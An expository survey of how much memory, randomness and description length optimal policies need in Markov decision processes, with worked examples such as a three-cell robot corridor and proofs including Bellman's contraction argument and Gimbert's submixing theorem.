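# How simple and how small can optimal policies be in Markov decision processes?

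## What does it mean for a class of policies to be expressive or succinct?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment that responds partly by chance. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the next state is drawn from a probability distribution that depends only on the current state and action. Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957. Operations researchers, roboticists and people who verify computer programs have used it since, and it is the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. Game theorists call it a strategy, and engineers call it a controller.

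We can ask two questions about how complicated a good policy has to be. The first is whether some simple class of policies, such as those that ignore the past, always includes one that does as well as any policy could. The second is how long a good policy is when written down. Researchers in several fields have answered parts of both questions, often using different terms.

### A corridor with three cells

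For example, a robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered from the left, with a charger in cell 1. The robot can go left or right. Its wheels slip, so a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. Moving into a wall does nothing. Each step that starts in cell 1 earns a reward of 1. These rules define a complete MDP that fits in a small table.

| State | Reward | After "left" | After "right" |
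|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | cell 1 | cell 2 (0.8), cell 1 (0.2) |
| Cell 2 | 0 | cell 1 (0.8), cell 2 (0.2) | cell 3 (0.8), cell 2 (0.2) |
| Cell 3 | 0 | cell 2 (0.8), cell 3 (0.2) | cell 3 |

An MDP generally consists of a set of states, a finite set of actions, a function that gives the distribution over next states for each state and action, and usually rewards. *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states, which matters when counters and stacks are involved.

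A history, such as "cell 3, left, cell 3, left, cell 2", is the record of states and actions so far, ending in the current state. In the most general sense, a policy is a function from histories to actions, or to probability distributions over actions if the agent may randomise. A pure policy never randomises. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only a signal that depends on the state, so its policy is a function of past signals and actions.

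An objective determines which policies are better than others. One example is expected discounted reward, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot always goes left. From cell 1 it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. From cell 2 the value V satisfies V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V), so V is about 8.78, and the same reasoning gives about 7.71 from cell 3. If the robot instead starts in cell 2, goes right once and then always goes left, it gets 0.9 × (0.8 × 7.71 + 0.2 × 8.78), about 7.13, which is worse. Going right first is also worse from cells 1 and 3. By Bellman's theory, when no such one-step change helps, the policy is optimal, meaning that no policy of any kind has a higher value. "Always go left" is therefore optimal.

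Other common objectives are the long-run average reward per step and the probability of ever reaching a target state. In an infinite MDP, the best value can be a limit that no single policy attains, as happens in MDPs that Ajdarów and colleagues study. In that case, one can only ask for an ε-optimal policy, whose value lies within ε of the best.

### What a policy may depend on

"Always go left" is a memoryless policy because its action depends only on the current state. The corridor has eight pure memoryless policies, since each of three cells gets one of two actions.

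Suppose instead that the robot has to patrol, visiting both ends infinitely often. A pure memoryless policy fails because it always moves in the same direction from cell 2. If it always moves left, for example, the robot never gets from cell 2 back to cell 3. One bit of memory is enough to solve this. A policy with memory is usually written as a Mealy machine, a finite automaton with outputs. It is a tuple (M, m_init, nxt, up), where M is a finite set of memory states, m_init is the initial one, nxt picks an action from the current memory state and the current MDP state, and up computes the next memory state from the memory state, the MDP state and the action. For the patrol, let M contain L and R and start in L. The function nxt gives "right" in cell 1 and "left" in cell 3, and in cell 2 it gives "left" if the memory is L and "right" if it is R. The function up sets the memory to R in cell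 1 and to L in cell 3, and leaves it unchanged in cell 2. Policies of this kind are called finite-memory policies, and a memoryless policy is the special case with a single memory state.

Next, suppose a bell in cell 3 rings an unpredictable number of times, and the robot must press a button in cell 1 exactly as often. No Mealy machine can do this, since the bell can always ring more times than the machine has memory states. A policy with a counter can, by adding one for each ring and subtracting one for each press. If the bell has two tones and the robot must play them back in reverse order, a counter is not enough, but a stack is. A stack is a last-in, first-out store of unlimited height, and a finite automaton equipped with one is a pushdown policy. Playing the tones back in their original order requires more than a stack, and calls for a policy with access to the whole history. Policies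 of this general kind are arbitrary functions of the history, and most of them cannot be written down, because there are uncountably many such functions and only countably many finite texts.

Control engineers mostly work with states that are vectors of real numbers, and their standard policy classes are separate from this hierarchy. A linear policy outputs a fixed matrix times the current state vector. A PID controller outputs a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

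Which class a policy belongs to depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe an office robot that earns 3 at each step when nobody is waiting for coffee and 1 when no mail is waiting. Mail delivery always works, while coffee delivery works with probability 0.3 per attempt. With two steps left, the robot does best to pick up the mail. With three left, it does best to fetch the coffee, because it has two chances to deliver it and so expects a reward of 2.43, against 2.0 for the mail. The policy therefore has to track the time remaining. If the state includes the time remaining, the same policy is memoryless, but over a larger set of states.

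In one-counter MDPs, too, a memoryless policy may not be small. A one-counter MDP is a finite MDP with a counter that each action raises by one, lowers by one or leaves unchanged. A configuration is the control state together with the counter value. A policy that is memoryless over configurations can still need a lot of memory if the agent cannot see the counter. There are infinitely many configurations, so the policy's table is infinitely long, and Ajdarów and colleagues note that such a policy may have no finite representation.

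### Two kinds of theorem

Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024) named the two questions in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*. An expressivity result shows that, for a given objective, every environment in a given class has an optimal policy in a fixed class of policies. The optimal policy may differ between environments, as long as it belongs to that class. A single environment with no optimal policy in the class refutes the claim.

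Game theorists had long asked the question in this form. In *Characterising memory in infinite games*, Casares and Ohlmann (2022) study games in which two players, Eve and Adam, push a token along the edges of a graph. They ask how little memory Eve needs to play optimally in all games with a given objective. An MDP is the variant in which chance replaces Adam.

Work on learning usually fixes a class of policies first and then searches for the best policy in it. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le et al., 2019) does this for an MDP and a class of programmatic policies, which are policies written in a small programming language. Its example is a program that controls the accelerator of a simulated racing car. If the language is too limited, even the best policy in the class can be much worse than the best policy overall. An expressivity result guarantees that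 the two are equally good.

Shabadi and colleagues list four existing examples, with support of varying strength. Theorems prove that optimal memoryless policies exist in MDPs and that optimal pushdown policies exist in systems with a stack. The PID controller example is based on the wide practical use of these controllers. The neural network example is based on universal approximation, the fact that a large enough network comes arbitrarily close to a given function, so it concerns approximate policies.

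A succinctness result bounds the size of optimal policies in terms of the size of the environment. An upper bound f(n) means that, for every environment of size n, the class contains an optimal policy of size at most f(n). A lower bound g(n) means that, for some family of environments, every optimal policy in the class for an environment of size n is larger than g(n). Both sizes are undefined until we choose a notation for policies and environments.

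### Size in which notation?

Suppose the corridor also has n lamps that flicker at random and don't affect the robot. The state now records which lamps are lit, so there are 3 × 2^n states. "Always go left" is still optimal and memoryless, but writing this three-word policy as a table with one row per state takes more than three billion rows for 30 lamps. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) makes the same observation with Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates that take the bits of the state as input and output an action. A policy that always takes the same action is exponentially large as a table but tiny as a circuit.

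Representing a policy as a Mealy machine can also make it look more complex than it is. Randour (2025), in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, gives the example of a small game in which the player must go round a loop N times to build up the energy for one move, and repeat this for ever. A Mealy machine needs N + 1 memory states, one for each value of the count, whereas an engineer would use one counter variable, which takes about log N bits. Randour argues that the policy looks this complex only because Mealy machines have no data structures. He also points out that the usual measure, the number of memory states, rates all memoryless policies as equally simple, even when one is plainly easier to explain than another.

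Other papers count bits instead. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) measures a memory structure by the number of bits that encode it. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, defines a policy's description length as the fewest bits that encode an optimal policy within a chosen coding class. This measure suits threshold policies. For example, in a corridor of a thousand cells with a charger at each end, the policy "go left up to cell 500, otherwise right" can be described with one number. Pokou argues that the complexity of regular policies like this depends on the boundary between the regions, not on the number of states. The description length also depends on the coding class chosen.

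A notation can also be too permissive, allowing short policies that are slow to run. For any finite MDP with discounted rewards, a program can solve the MDP and then take the best action. This program is barely longer than the description of the MDP, but each decision may take as long as solving the MDP. Measuring policies by circuit size avoids this problem, because a circuit with few gates is also quick to evaluate. Circuit size is therefore the most general measure of how short a fast policy can be.

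The size of an MDP also depends on how it is represented. An explicit MDP lists every state and transition probability. A factored MDP describes a state as an assignment of values to variables and gives the dynamics by a short rule. Liberatore's example has ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. The factored description needs little more than that sentence, whereas the explicit one has 2^10 states and 10 × 2^20 transition probabilities.

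*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives a richer example. An administrator looks after m computers in a ring, earns money for each one that works, and can reboot one per step. Each computer's next status depends only on its own status, its neighbour's status and whether the administrator reboots it. A working computer keeps working with probability 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed. A few such numbers, reused for every computer, specify the transitions among all 2^m states.

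In an explicit MDP where memoryless policies suffice, succinctness is hardly an issue, because a policy table with one row per state is no longer than the list of states in the environment's description. In a factored MDP, the same table is exponentially longer than the environment's description, so it matters whether a shorter representation of the policy exists. Liberatore proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that sometimes none is much shorter than the table.

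### Existing, computing and writing down

A good policy can be hard to find without being complicated. Liberatore illustrates this with the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The answer is one bit, yet no algorithm finds it for every program. Similarly, finding an optimal policy can be undecidable even when the policy is very short.

The size of an optimal policy does not determine how much work an algorithm does to find it, even in explicit, finite MDPs where optimal policies are known to exist. Howard's policy iteration (1960) computes the value of the current policy, switches every state at once to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until nothing changes. Dantzig's rule switches only the state with the largest gain before recomputing the values. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong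 and Ye, 2026) constructs deterministic MDPs with at most two actions per state on which Howard's method takes exponentially many rounds in the number of states. The method's successive policies run through the binary numbers one at a time. Dantzig's rule needs only polynomially many rounds on deterministic MDPs, although both methods end with an optimal policy that is a table with one entry per state.

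The designer of a policy language has to care about both expressiveness and succinctness. Shabadi and colleagues pose this explicitly as a design problem, which is to define, for a given class of environments, a small programming language in which every environment of the class has an optimal policy, and then to find out how large those programs are. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A language that contains every lookup table has an optimal policy for any finite MDP with discounted rewards, and a language whose only program is "always go left" has no long programs.

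Shabadi and colleagues want a policy class to be both expressive and succinct so that people can read and verify its policies, a learning algorithm can find them, and they carry over to new situations. A proof of expressivity with no bound on size allows the optimal program to have a billion lines, too many for anyone to read. A short program in a language with no such proof may be easy to read but perform badly, and there is no way of knowing how much reward it gives up. Shabadi and colleagues proved both guarantees for one class of gridworlds, which are two-dimensional maps that an agent must cross to reach a target. They leave open how much shorter a program could be if its user accepted slightly less than optimal performance.

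## When is a memoryless policy enough?

The oldest expressivity result is that every finite MDP with expected discounted reward has a pure memoryless policy that does as well as any policy, even one that uses the whole history and randomizes. "Always go left" in the corridor is one such memoryless policy. The proof is short, and its assumptions are easy to identify.

### The proof for discounted reward

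Write r(s, a) for the reward for taking action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′, and γ for the discount factor. Let V be any function that gives each state a number, as a guess at how much reward the agent can collect from there. The Bellman operator T turns this guess into a new one:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The new guess is the most the agent can get by choosing one action well and then collecting V at the next state. The Bellman equation is V = TV, and a function solves it if looking one more step ahead changes nothing.

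The operator is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose V and W differ by at most d in every state. For a fixed action, the two bracketed expressions differ by γ times an average of such differences, so by at most γd. Taking the maximum over actions preserves this bound, so TV and TW also differ by at most γd in every state. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the Bellman equation therefore has exactly one solution V\*, and repeatedly applying T to any starting guess converges to it. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

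A greedy policy π picks, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in V\* = TV\*. Replacing the maximum in T with π's action gives another contraction, whose only fixed point is the value of π. Since π attains the maximum, V\* is also a fixed point of this operator, so the value of π is V\*.

No policy earns more than V\*, even with memory and randomness. Let σ be any policy. After any history that ends in s, the expected reward of σ's next action plus γ times the expected V\* of the next state is at most V\*(s), because V\*(s) is the maximum of this quantity over actions. Applying this inequality n times from a start state s₀ shows that σ's expected discounted reward over the first n steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V\* at step n, is at most V\*(s₀). The last term vanishes as n grows because V\* is bounded, so σ earns at most V\*(s₀).

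The policy can ignore history because the rewards and transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the inequality holds after any history. The proof needs finitely many actions so that the maximum exists, but it needs finitely many states only to keep the rewards bounded. Lloyd Shapley used an operator argument of this kind in 1953 for two-player games, according to Gimbert and Kelmendi (2014), *Two-Player Perfect-Information Shift-Invariant Submixing Stochastic Games Are Half-Positional*.

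### A worked example

Suppose an MDP has two states, s and t. In s, the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1, or move to t, which gives a reward of 0. The only action in t gives a reward of 3 and keeps the agent in t.

From t the agent collects 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + …, which is 3/(1 − γ). Moving from s is therefore worth 3γ/(1 − γ), and staying for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ). Moving is better exactly when γ exceeds 1/3. What about staying for a while first? Staying k times and then moving is worth

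[1 + γᵏ(3γ − 1)] / (1 − γ).

If γ is above 1/3, the return from staying k times and then moving is largest at k = 0, so the agent should move immediately. If γ is below 1/3, the return keeps growing with k, so the agent should never move. At exactly 1/3, every choice of k is worth 1.5. An agent that has already stayed a hundred times faces the same comparison as one that has just arrived, so the choice does not depend on the past.

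For example, when γ = 0.9, V\* is 27 in s and 30 in t. Starting from a guess of 0 in both states, one round of T gives 1 in s and 3 in t, and the next gives 2.7 and 5.7. The largest error falls from 30 to 27 to 24.3. In s, staying looks better in the first round (1 against 0), but moving looks better in the second (2.7 against 1.9).

### Why a deadline adds a clock

The maximising action changes between those two rounds in the same way that an agent's best action can change as a deadline approaches. Starting from V = 0, n rounds of T give the most that the agent can earn in exactly n steps, and the maximising action in round n is the best one to take with n steps left. This action can differ from round to round.

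For an example where this makes every memoryless policy suboptimal, let the move fail half the time, earning 0 and leaving the agent in s, and give the agent three steps without discounting. With one step left, the agent should stay, because moving earns nothing before time runs out. With two left, staying and moving are both worth 2. With three left, moving is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4 and staying is worth 3. The best policy moves first and stays on the last step if the agent is still in s. Always moving earns 3.75 on average, always staying earns 3, and memoryless randomisation does not help. The agent needs to know the time, as the office robot did when it chose between coffee and mail. With an infinite horizon and a fixed discount factor, the future looks the same at every visit to s, so the agent does not need to know the time.

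### Other objectives

Pure memoryless policies are also enough in finite MDPs for the following objectives:

- Reachability and safety, the probability of ever entering a target set or of never entering a bad one.
- Büchi and co-Büchi, the probability of visiting a set infinitely often or only finitely often.
- Parity. Each state has a whole-number priority, and a run succeeds if the highest priority that it shows infinitely often is even. Büchi is the case with priorities 1 and 2.
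- The long-run average reward.
- The expected limsup or liminf of the rewards, which measure the best and worst rewards that keep recurring.

Researchers first proved these results one at a time, by unrelated methods. Gimbert and Kelmendi recount that Cyrus Derman proved in 1962 that memoryless policies are enough for the long-run average, by reducing the problem to discounted rewards, and that Gillette's 1957 proof for the two-player version had an error that Liggett and Lippman fixed in 1969. The Bellman proof does not carry over to the long-run average, because without discounting the Bellman operator T is no longer a contraction.

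### A common reason

Gimbert, in *Pure stationary optimal strategies in Markov decision processes*, found a property that most of these objectives share. Label each transition with a reward or a colour, so that a run produces an infinite sequence of labels, and let φ be the payoff of that sequence. The agent maximises the expected value of φ. Two conditions matter:

- φ is prefix-independent if deleting a finite beginning never changes the payoff, that is, φ(uv) = φ(v) for every finite u.
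- φ is submixing if interleaving two sequences never beats both of them, that is, φ(u₀v₀u₁v₁…) ≤ max{φ(u₀u₁…), φ(v₀v₁…)} for all finite non-empty blocks.

Gimbert's theorem is that if φ has both properties, every finite MDP with payoff φ has a pure memoryless optimal policy.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. We pick a state s with at least two actions, divide them into two groups, and let M₀ and M₁ be the MDPs in which only the first or only the second group, respectively, remains available at s. By induction each has an optimal pure memoryless policy, so it is enough to show that having both groups available gives no higher value than having only the better one. We cut a run at every visit to s. The pieces that begin with an action from the first group form a run of M₀, and the other pieces form a run of M₁. The original run interleaves these two runs, so by submixing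 its payoff is at most the larger of theirs. If the run stops using one of the groups at some point, we can ignore everything before that point by prefix-independence.

This argument has a gap, because the agent might gain from having two random runs, just as the higher of two dice is on average better than one die. A zero-one law rules this out. As a run unfolds, the expected payoff given the history converges to the run's actual payoff. At each return to s, that expectation is at most the value of s. So, with probability 1, a run of M₀ that returns to s forever has a payoff of at most the value of s in M₀, and the same holds for M₁.

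The long-run average, defined as the limsup of the average reward over the first n steps, passes the test. A finite beginning does not affect it. After any number of steps, the average of an interleaved sequence is a weighted average of the averages of its two parts so far, so it is at most the larger one, and the same inequality holds for the limsup.

The corridor patrol, which Randour states as "see a and b infinitely often", is prefix-independent but not submixing, because aaa… and bbb… both have payoff 0 while their interleaving abab… has payoff 1. The robot needs one bit of memory, so no memoryless policy is enough. *Discounting the Past* (2021) studies a payoff that gives old rewards less weight than recent ones. This payoff is also prefix-independent but not submixing, and optimal policies can need unbounded memory even when nothing is random and there is no opponent.

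A payoff that fails the test may still have an optimal memoryless policy. One example is the long-run average defined by the liminf. Take a sequence made of blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s, each block vastly longer than everything before it, and a second sequence with the 0s and 1s swapped. Both have a liminf average of 0, but alternating their entries gives an average of 1/2, so the payoff is not submixing. *Pure and Stationary Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Global Preferences* (2016), by Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka, explains why a memoryless policy is still optimal. Under a memoryless policy, a finite MDP becomes a finite Markov chain, where the averages converge with probability 1. The memoryless policy that is best for the limsup therefore has the same value under the liminf, and no policy can do better because its liminf average cannot exceed its limsup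 average.

Reachability and discounted reward reduce to prefix-independent payoffs, although they are not prefix-independent themselves. Reachability becomes a Büchi objective if the target states are made impossible to leave. For discounted reward, the modified process stops at each step with probability 1 − γ and then repeats the reward from that step, divided by 1 − γ, forever. Its expected long-run average reward equals the expected discounted reward of the original process.

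Gimbert's conditions also make it easy to construct new objectives for which a memoryless policy is enough. If a payoff is prefix-independent and submixing, so is any increasing function of it, and so is any weighted sum of it with the liminf of the rewards. An agent that maximises the probability that its long-run average is at least 0 therefore needs no memory. Given a choice between a sure average of 1 and a fair coin toss between 4 and −1, this agent takes the sure 1, even though the toss has a higher expected average of 1.5.

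The same change of goal has a different result for discounted sums. Memoryless policies are enough to maximise the expected discounted sum. In *Arena-Independent Finite-Memory Determinacy in Stochastic Games*, Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues (2021) instead consider maximising the probability that the discounted sum is at least 0. Memoryless policies are still enough when there is no randomness, but with random transitions no fixed amount of memory works for all environments. Intuitively, the agent needs memory because how much risk it should take depends on how much it has already won or lost.

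Under the weak parity objective, a run succeeds if the highest priority that appears in it is even. Memoryless policies are enough for this objective in one-player environments without randomness, but not in MDPs. In one small MDP, a fair coin first shows the agent priority 1 or priority 2. Either way, the agent then reaches the same state, where it chooses between a safe option that shows priority 0 and a gamble that shows priority 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best policy takes the safe option after a 2, which wins for certain, and gambles after a 1, which wins half the time. This policy wins with probability 3/4, while every memoryless policy wins with probability 1/2. The example refutes Gimbert's conjecture that a payoff which needs no memory in one-player environments without randomness also needs none in MDPs.

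### Conditions that are also necessary

Gimbert and Zielonka (2005) showed exactly when memoryless policies are enough in games without randomness. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues explain and extend this result in *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020). Two players with opposite preferences take turns on a finite graph, and a preference relation ranks infinite sequences of labels. Roughly, the relation is monotone if putting the same finite prefix in front of two sequences cannot reverse a strict preference between them, and selective if mixing two sequences cannot give one that is strictly better than both. Both players have optimal memoryless policies on every finite graph if and only if the relation and its inverse are monotone and selective.

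Discounted reward is monotone although it is not prefix-independent. A prefix of length k multiplies the value of what follows by γᵏ and adds a constant, which preserves the order of continuations. An objective that requires the agent to repeat the first label, a or b, forever is not monotone, because aaa… is better than bbb… after a and worse after b. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues point out why objectives that are not monotone require memory. We can draw a graph in which two paths, one for each prefix, lead to the same state, and the agent must remember which path it took. If the relation is not selective, the agent needs memory in a graph with two loops through one state, because it gains by alternating between the loops.

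These conditions are stated for graphs, and the coin flip in the weak parity example shows that they are not sufficient for MDPs. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues found similar conditions that are necessary and sufficient for MDPs. No such conditions were known before, even for the memoryless case.

### From one player to two

Checking these conditions can be tedious, but a corollary of Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem often makes it unnecessary. If each player has optimal memoryless policies in all finite games where the other player has no choices, then both have them in all finite two-player games. One-player games on a graph are path-finding problems, so they are much easier to analyse. Gimbert and Zielonka later proved a version with randomness. If the maximiser and the minimiser each have optimal pure memoryless policies in all finite MDPs, then both have them in every finite two-player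 stochastic game with perfect information, where the players take turns and see everything.

The theorem needs both hypotheses. An anonymous reviewer of Gimbert and Kelmendi's paper suggested that the maximiser's MDPs alone might settle the question for the maximiser, but the paper gives a counterexample. The payoff is 0 if the sequence of labels eventually follows the pattern a b² a b⁴ a b⁶…, and 1 otherwise. In an MDP every memoryless policy is optimal for the maximiser, since a finite Markov chain has probability zero of producing that pattern. In some two-player games, however, an opponent with unlimited memory can complete the pattern against any pure memoryless policy, so the maximiser has to randomise or use memory. Gimbert and Kelmendi proved that if the payoff satisfies Gimbert's two conditions, prefix-independence and submixing, the maximiser has a pure memoryless optimal policy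 in every finite two-player stochastic game with perfect information, even if the opponent needs memory.

The step from one player to two can fail when policies use finite memory instead of none. Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues give an example in which one player wins if a running sum of integers tends to infinity or hits zero infinitely often. Finite memory is enough for each player alone. In the two-player game, the opponent can push the sum as high as it likes before handing over the move, so the first player needs unbounded memory to count back to zero. They also proved that the step holds when one fixed memory structure works for all graphs, and Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues extended this result from graphs to stochastic games. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that the step can also fail for randomised memoryless policies.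 It constructs a prefix-independent objective for which both players have optimal policies of this kind in all MDPs, but the maximiser needs infinite memory in a two-player game with no random transitions.

A robust MDP can be read as such a game. Its transition probabilities are uncertain, typically because they are estimates from data, so each state and action has a set of possible distributions. After seeing the agent's action, an adversarial environment picks one from the set. For discounted reward, the Bellman argument still works with almost no change. The operator takes a minimum over distributions inside the maximum over actions, and the minima of two lists, like their maxima, differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries.

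For parity objectives, which are harder, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* that both the agent and the environment have pure memoryless optimal policies when linear inequalities define the uncertainty sets. Each such set is a polytope, so the problem can be written as an ordinary stochastic game in which the environment picks a corner, but that game can be exponentially larger. Their algorithm improves the agent's policy step by step without building the game. It scaled much better than solving the explicit game on two benchmarks where the number of possible next states grows with the problem, but was slower on Frozen Lake, where that number is small.

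### Infinite state spaces

Some infinite MDPs have no optimal policy. Suppose that in each state n the agent can either stop, which reaches the target with probability 1 − 1/n, or move on to state n + 1. The agent can bring this probability as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough, so every state has value 1. No policy attains this value, because stopping in any state gives less than 1 and never stopping gives 0. But for any ε > 0, the memoryless policy "stop once n is at least 1/ε" is ε-optimal.

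The Bellman argument fails for this MDP. The Bellman equation is V(n) = max{1 − 1/n, V(n + 1)}. The constant functions 1 and 2 both solve it, and the greedy policy for either is to move on forever, which earns nothing. Discounting fixes the problem. With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the best choice is to stop in state 4, which gives a discounted return of about 0.55.

What remains true for infinite MDPs depends on the objective. For countable MDPs, whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, Stefan Kiefer, Richard Mayr, Mahsa Shirmohammadi and co-authors determined which parity objectives need infinite memory in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017), and what kind of infinite memory they need in *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020). The table gives the memory that ε-optimal policies need. An MDP is finitely branching if each state has finitely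 many possible successors, and a step counter records how many steps have passed.

| Objective | Finitely branching | Infinitely branching |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | none | none |
| Safety, co-Büchi | none | step counter |
| Büchi, parity in general | step counter and one bit | step counter and one bit |

Randomisation does not reduce any of these requirements.

A simple example shows why Büchi objectives can need infinite memory. An agent must return to a home state infinitely often. Each time it is home, it chooses a number i, then returns with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ and is otherwise lost. A finite-memory policy has a fixed minimum risk per trip, so it eventually loses the agent. A policy that chooses k + 1, then k + 2, and so on has a total risk of at most 2⁻ᵏ. A step counter is enough memory here, because the agent can work out from the time how many trips it has made.

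Theodore Hill asked in 1979 whether a step counter is always enough for ε-optimal Büchi policies. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues showed that it is not in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019). Their MDP is a chain of ever larger trees. In each tree the agent can look for a goal state, at some risk of ruin, or play safe. If it always looks, the risks add up and it is ruined with probability 1, and if it always plays safe, it never sees a goal. The right policy is to look until it has found one goal in the current tree and then play safe until the next tree. This takes one bit of memory, because the agent cannot work out from the step count whether it has already found a goal in the current tree. Every policy that uses only the state and a step counter succeeds with probability 0, whereas one-bit policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to 1. They also proved that a step counter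 and one bit are enough in every countable MDP. The 2020 paper extended this to all parity objectives. One bit is enough for any number of priorities, although the obvious construction needs more bits for more priorities because it also stores which even priority the agent is trying to win with.

When an optimal policy exists, it can be simpler than the ε-optimal policies needed when none exists. For Büchi objectives, it can be pure and memoryless, even with infinite branching. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, found a similar gap for the objective that the limsup of the rewards is at least 0. In an infinite MDP this is broader than Büchi, since the rewards −1/2, −1/3, −1/4, … satisfy it without reaching 0. The ε-optimal policies again need a step counter and one bit. Optimal policies, where they exist, need either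 a step counter or randomness, and randomized ones can be memoryless.

Infinite memory can be necessary even when the MDP has a short description, such as a finite MDP with a single counter. In an example from Kiefer and colleagues' 2017 paper, with priorities 1, 2 and 3, the agent repeatedly climbs a ladder and returns to the bottom. The higher it climbs, the smaller its chance of seeing the fatal priority 3 on the way back. The policy that climbs i rungs on the i-th trip succeeds with probability 1, while every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0.

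## When does optimal behaviour need memory or randomness?

In a finite MDP, an agent that sees the state and pursues one of the standard objectives can act optimally without memory or randomness. It may need one or both if it has several goals, its score isn't an expected reward, or part of the state is hidden.

### Several goals at once

The corridor patrol needs its one bit of memory because it combines two Büchi objectives, one for each end. A pure memoryless policy is enough for either objective alone, but the two require opposite moves from cell 2.

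Other combinations need randomness. In an example from Randour, the agent makes a single choice between a state labelled a and a state labelled b, and it must reach each with probability at least 1/2. A pure policy always reaches one and never the other, and memory doesn't help because nothing has happened yet when the agent chooses. Choosing each state with probability 1/2 meets both requirements.

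Randomness does not help an agent with unlimited memory maximise a single expected payoff, because choosing at random between two policies gives the average of their payoffs, which cannot exceed the larger one. It can help when there are two payoffs. If one policy has expected payoffs (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), choosing between them with a fair coin gives (1/2, 1/2), which neither policy achieves on its own.

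An agent with several payoffs usually has no single best policy. Instead it has Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every payoff and better on at least one. Randour describes a commuter who wants a high probability of arriving within 40 minutes and a low expected travel time. The bike always takes the same time, and the train runs late with probability 3/4. One pure policy always waits for the train. Others try the train a fixed number of times and then cycle, so they need memory to count attempts. If the commuter tosses a coin at home to choose between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling, the result is a combination of payoffs that no pure policy achieves.

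Randour and James Main proved that this recipe works whenever the payoffs have finite expectations, because every achievable combination is then a weighted average of combinations that pure policies achieve. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets, an agent with d payoffs needs to mix at most d + 1 pure policies, though each may need memory.

A pure policy can need infinite memory even in an MDP with two states and deterministic transitions. Suppose the agent earns 2 points of one kind for each step it stays in state s, 2 points of another kind for each step it stays in state t, and nothing for moving between them. It wants both long-run averages to be at least 1. It can achieve this by staying k steps in each state on its k-th round, since the moves become ever rarer and both averages tend to 1. A pure policy with finite memory fails because it eventually repeats a fixed cycle. If the cycle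 includes both states, a fixed fraction of its steps are moves, so the two averages add up to less than 2. If it includes only one state, one of the averages is 0.

### When one memory structure is enough

Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues study a policy's memory separately from its choice of actions. Their memory structure is a Mealy machine without the function that picks actions. It updates using only the labels of the transitions, which game theorists call colours, so this kind of memory is called "chromatic". Because the structure does not refer to particular environment states, it can be used with any environment. Pairing each environment state with each memory state gives a larger environment, called the product. A memoryless policy in the product is the same as a policy in the original environment that uses this memory structure.

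Their theorem generalises the one by Gimbert and Zielonka on monotone and selective preferences, by comparing only histories that the memory structure does not distinguish:

- A preference relation is monotone modulo the structure if, whenever two prefixes lead to the same memory state, switching from one prefix to the other never reverses a strict preference between two sets of continuations.
- It is selective modulo the structure if mixing loops that return to the same memory state never gives a result strictly better than repeating one loop or leaving.

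Both players have optimal policies based on a given structure in every finite game without chance if and only if the relation and its inverse have both properties modulo that structure. If only one player makes choices, the conditions on that player's relation alone are necessary and sufficient. Bouyer, Oualhadj and colleagues found conditions of the same form for MDPs.

Suppose the agent must visit targets a and b at least once each, in any order. This preference is not monotone, because after seeing a the agent prefers seeing b forever to seeing a forever, and after seeing b it prefers the reverse. It is not selective either, because the agent can succeed by combining a loop through a with a loop through b, but not by repeating either loop alone.

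One bit that records whether the run has visited a restores monotonicity. Among runs that have not visited a, some still have to visit both targets and others only a. Every continuation that succeeds after a run of the first kind also succeeds after one of the second, so no strict preference can reverse. The same reasoning applies to runs that have visited a. A second bit, which records whether the run has visited either target, restores selectivity. Before this bit changes, loops that return to the same memory state contain no target, so mixing them cannot reach one. After it changes, at most one target is missing, and any mixture that reaches it must contain a loop or an exit that reaches it alone. One of the four combinations of the two bits cannot occur, so three memory states are enough in every finite game.

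The theorem tests a proposed memory structure. It does not help to find one, or to tell which is the smallest.

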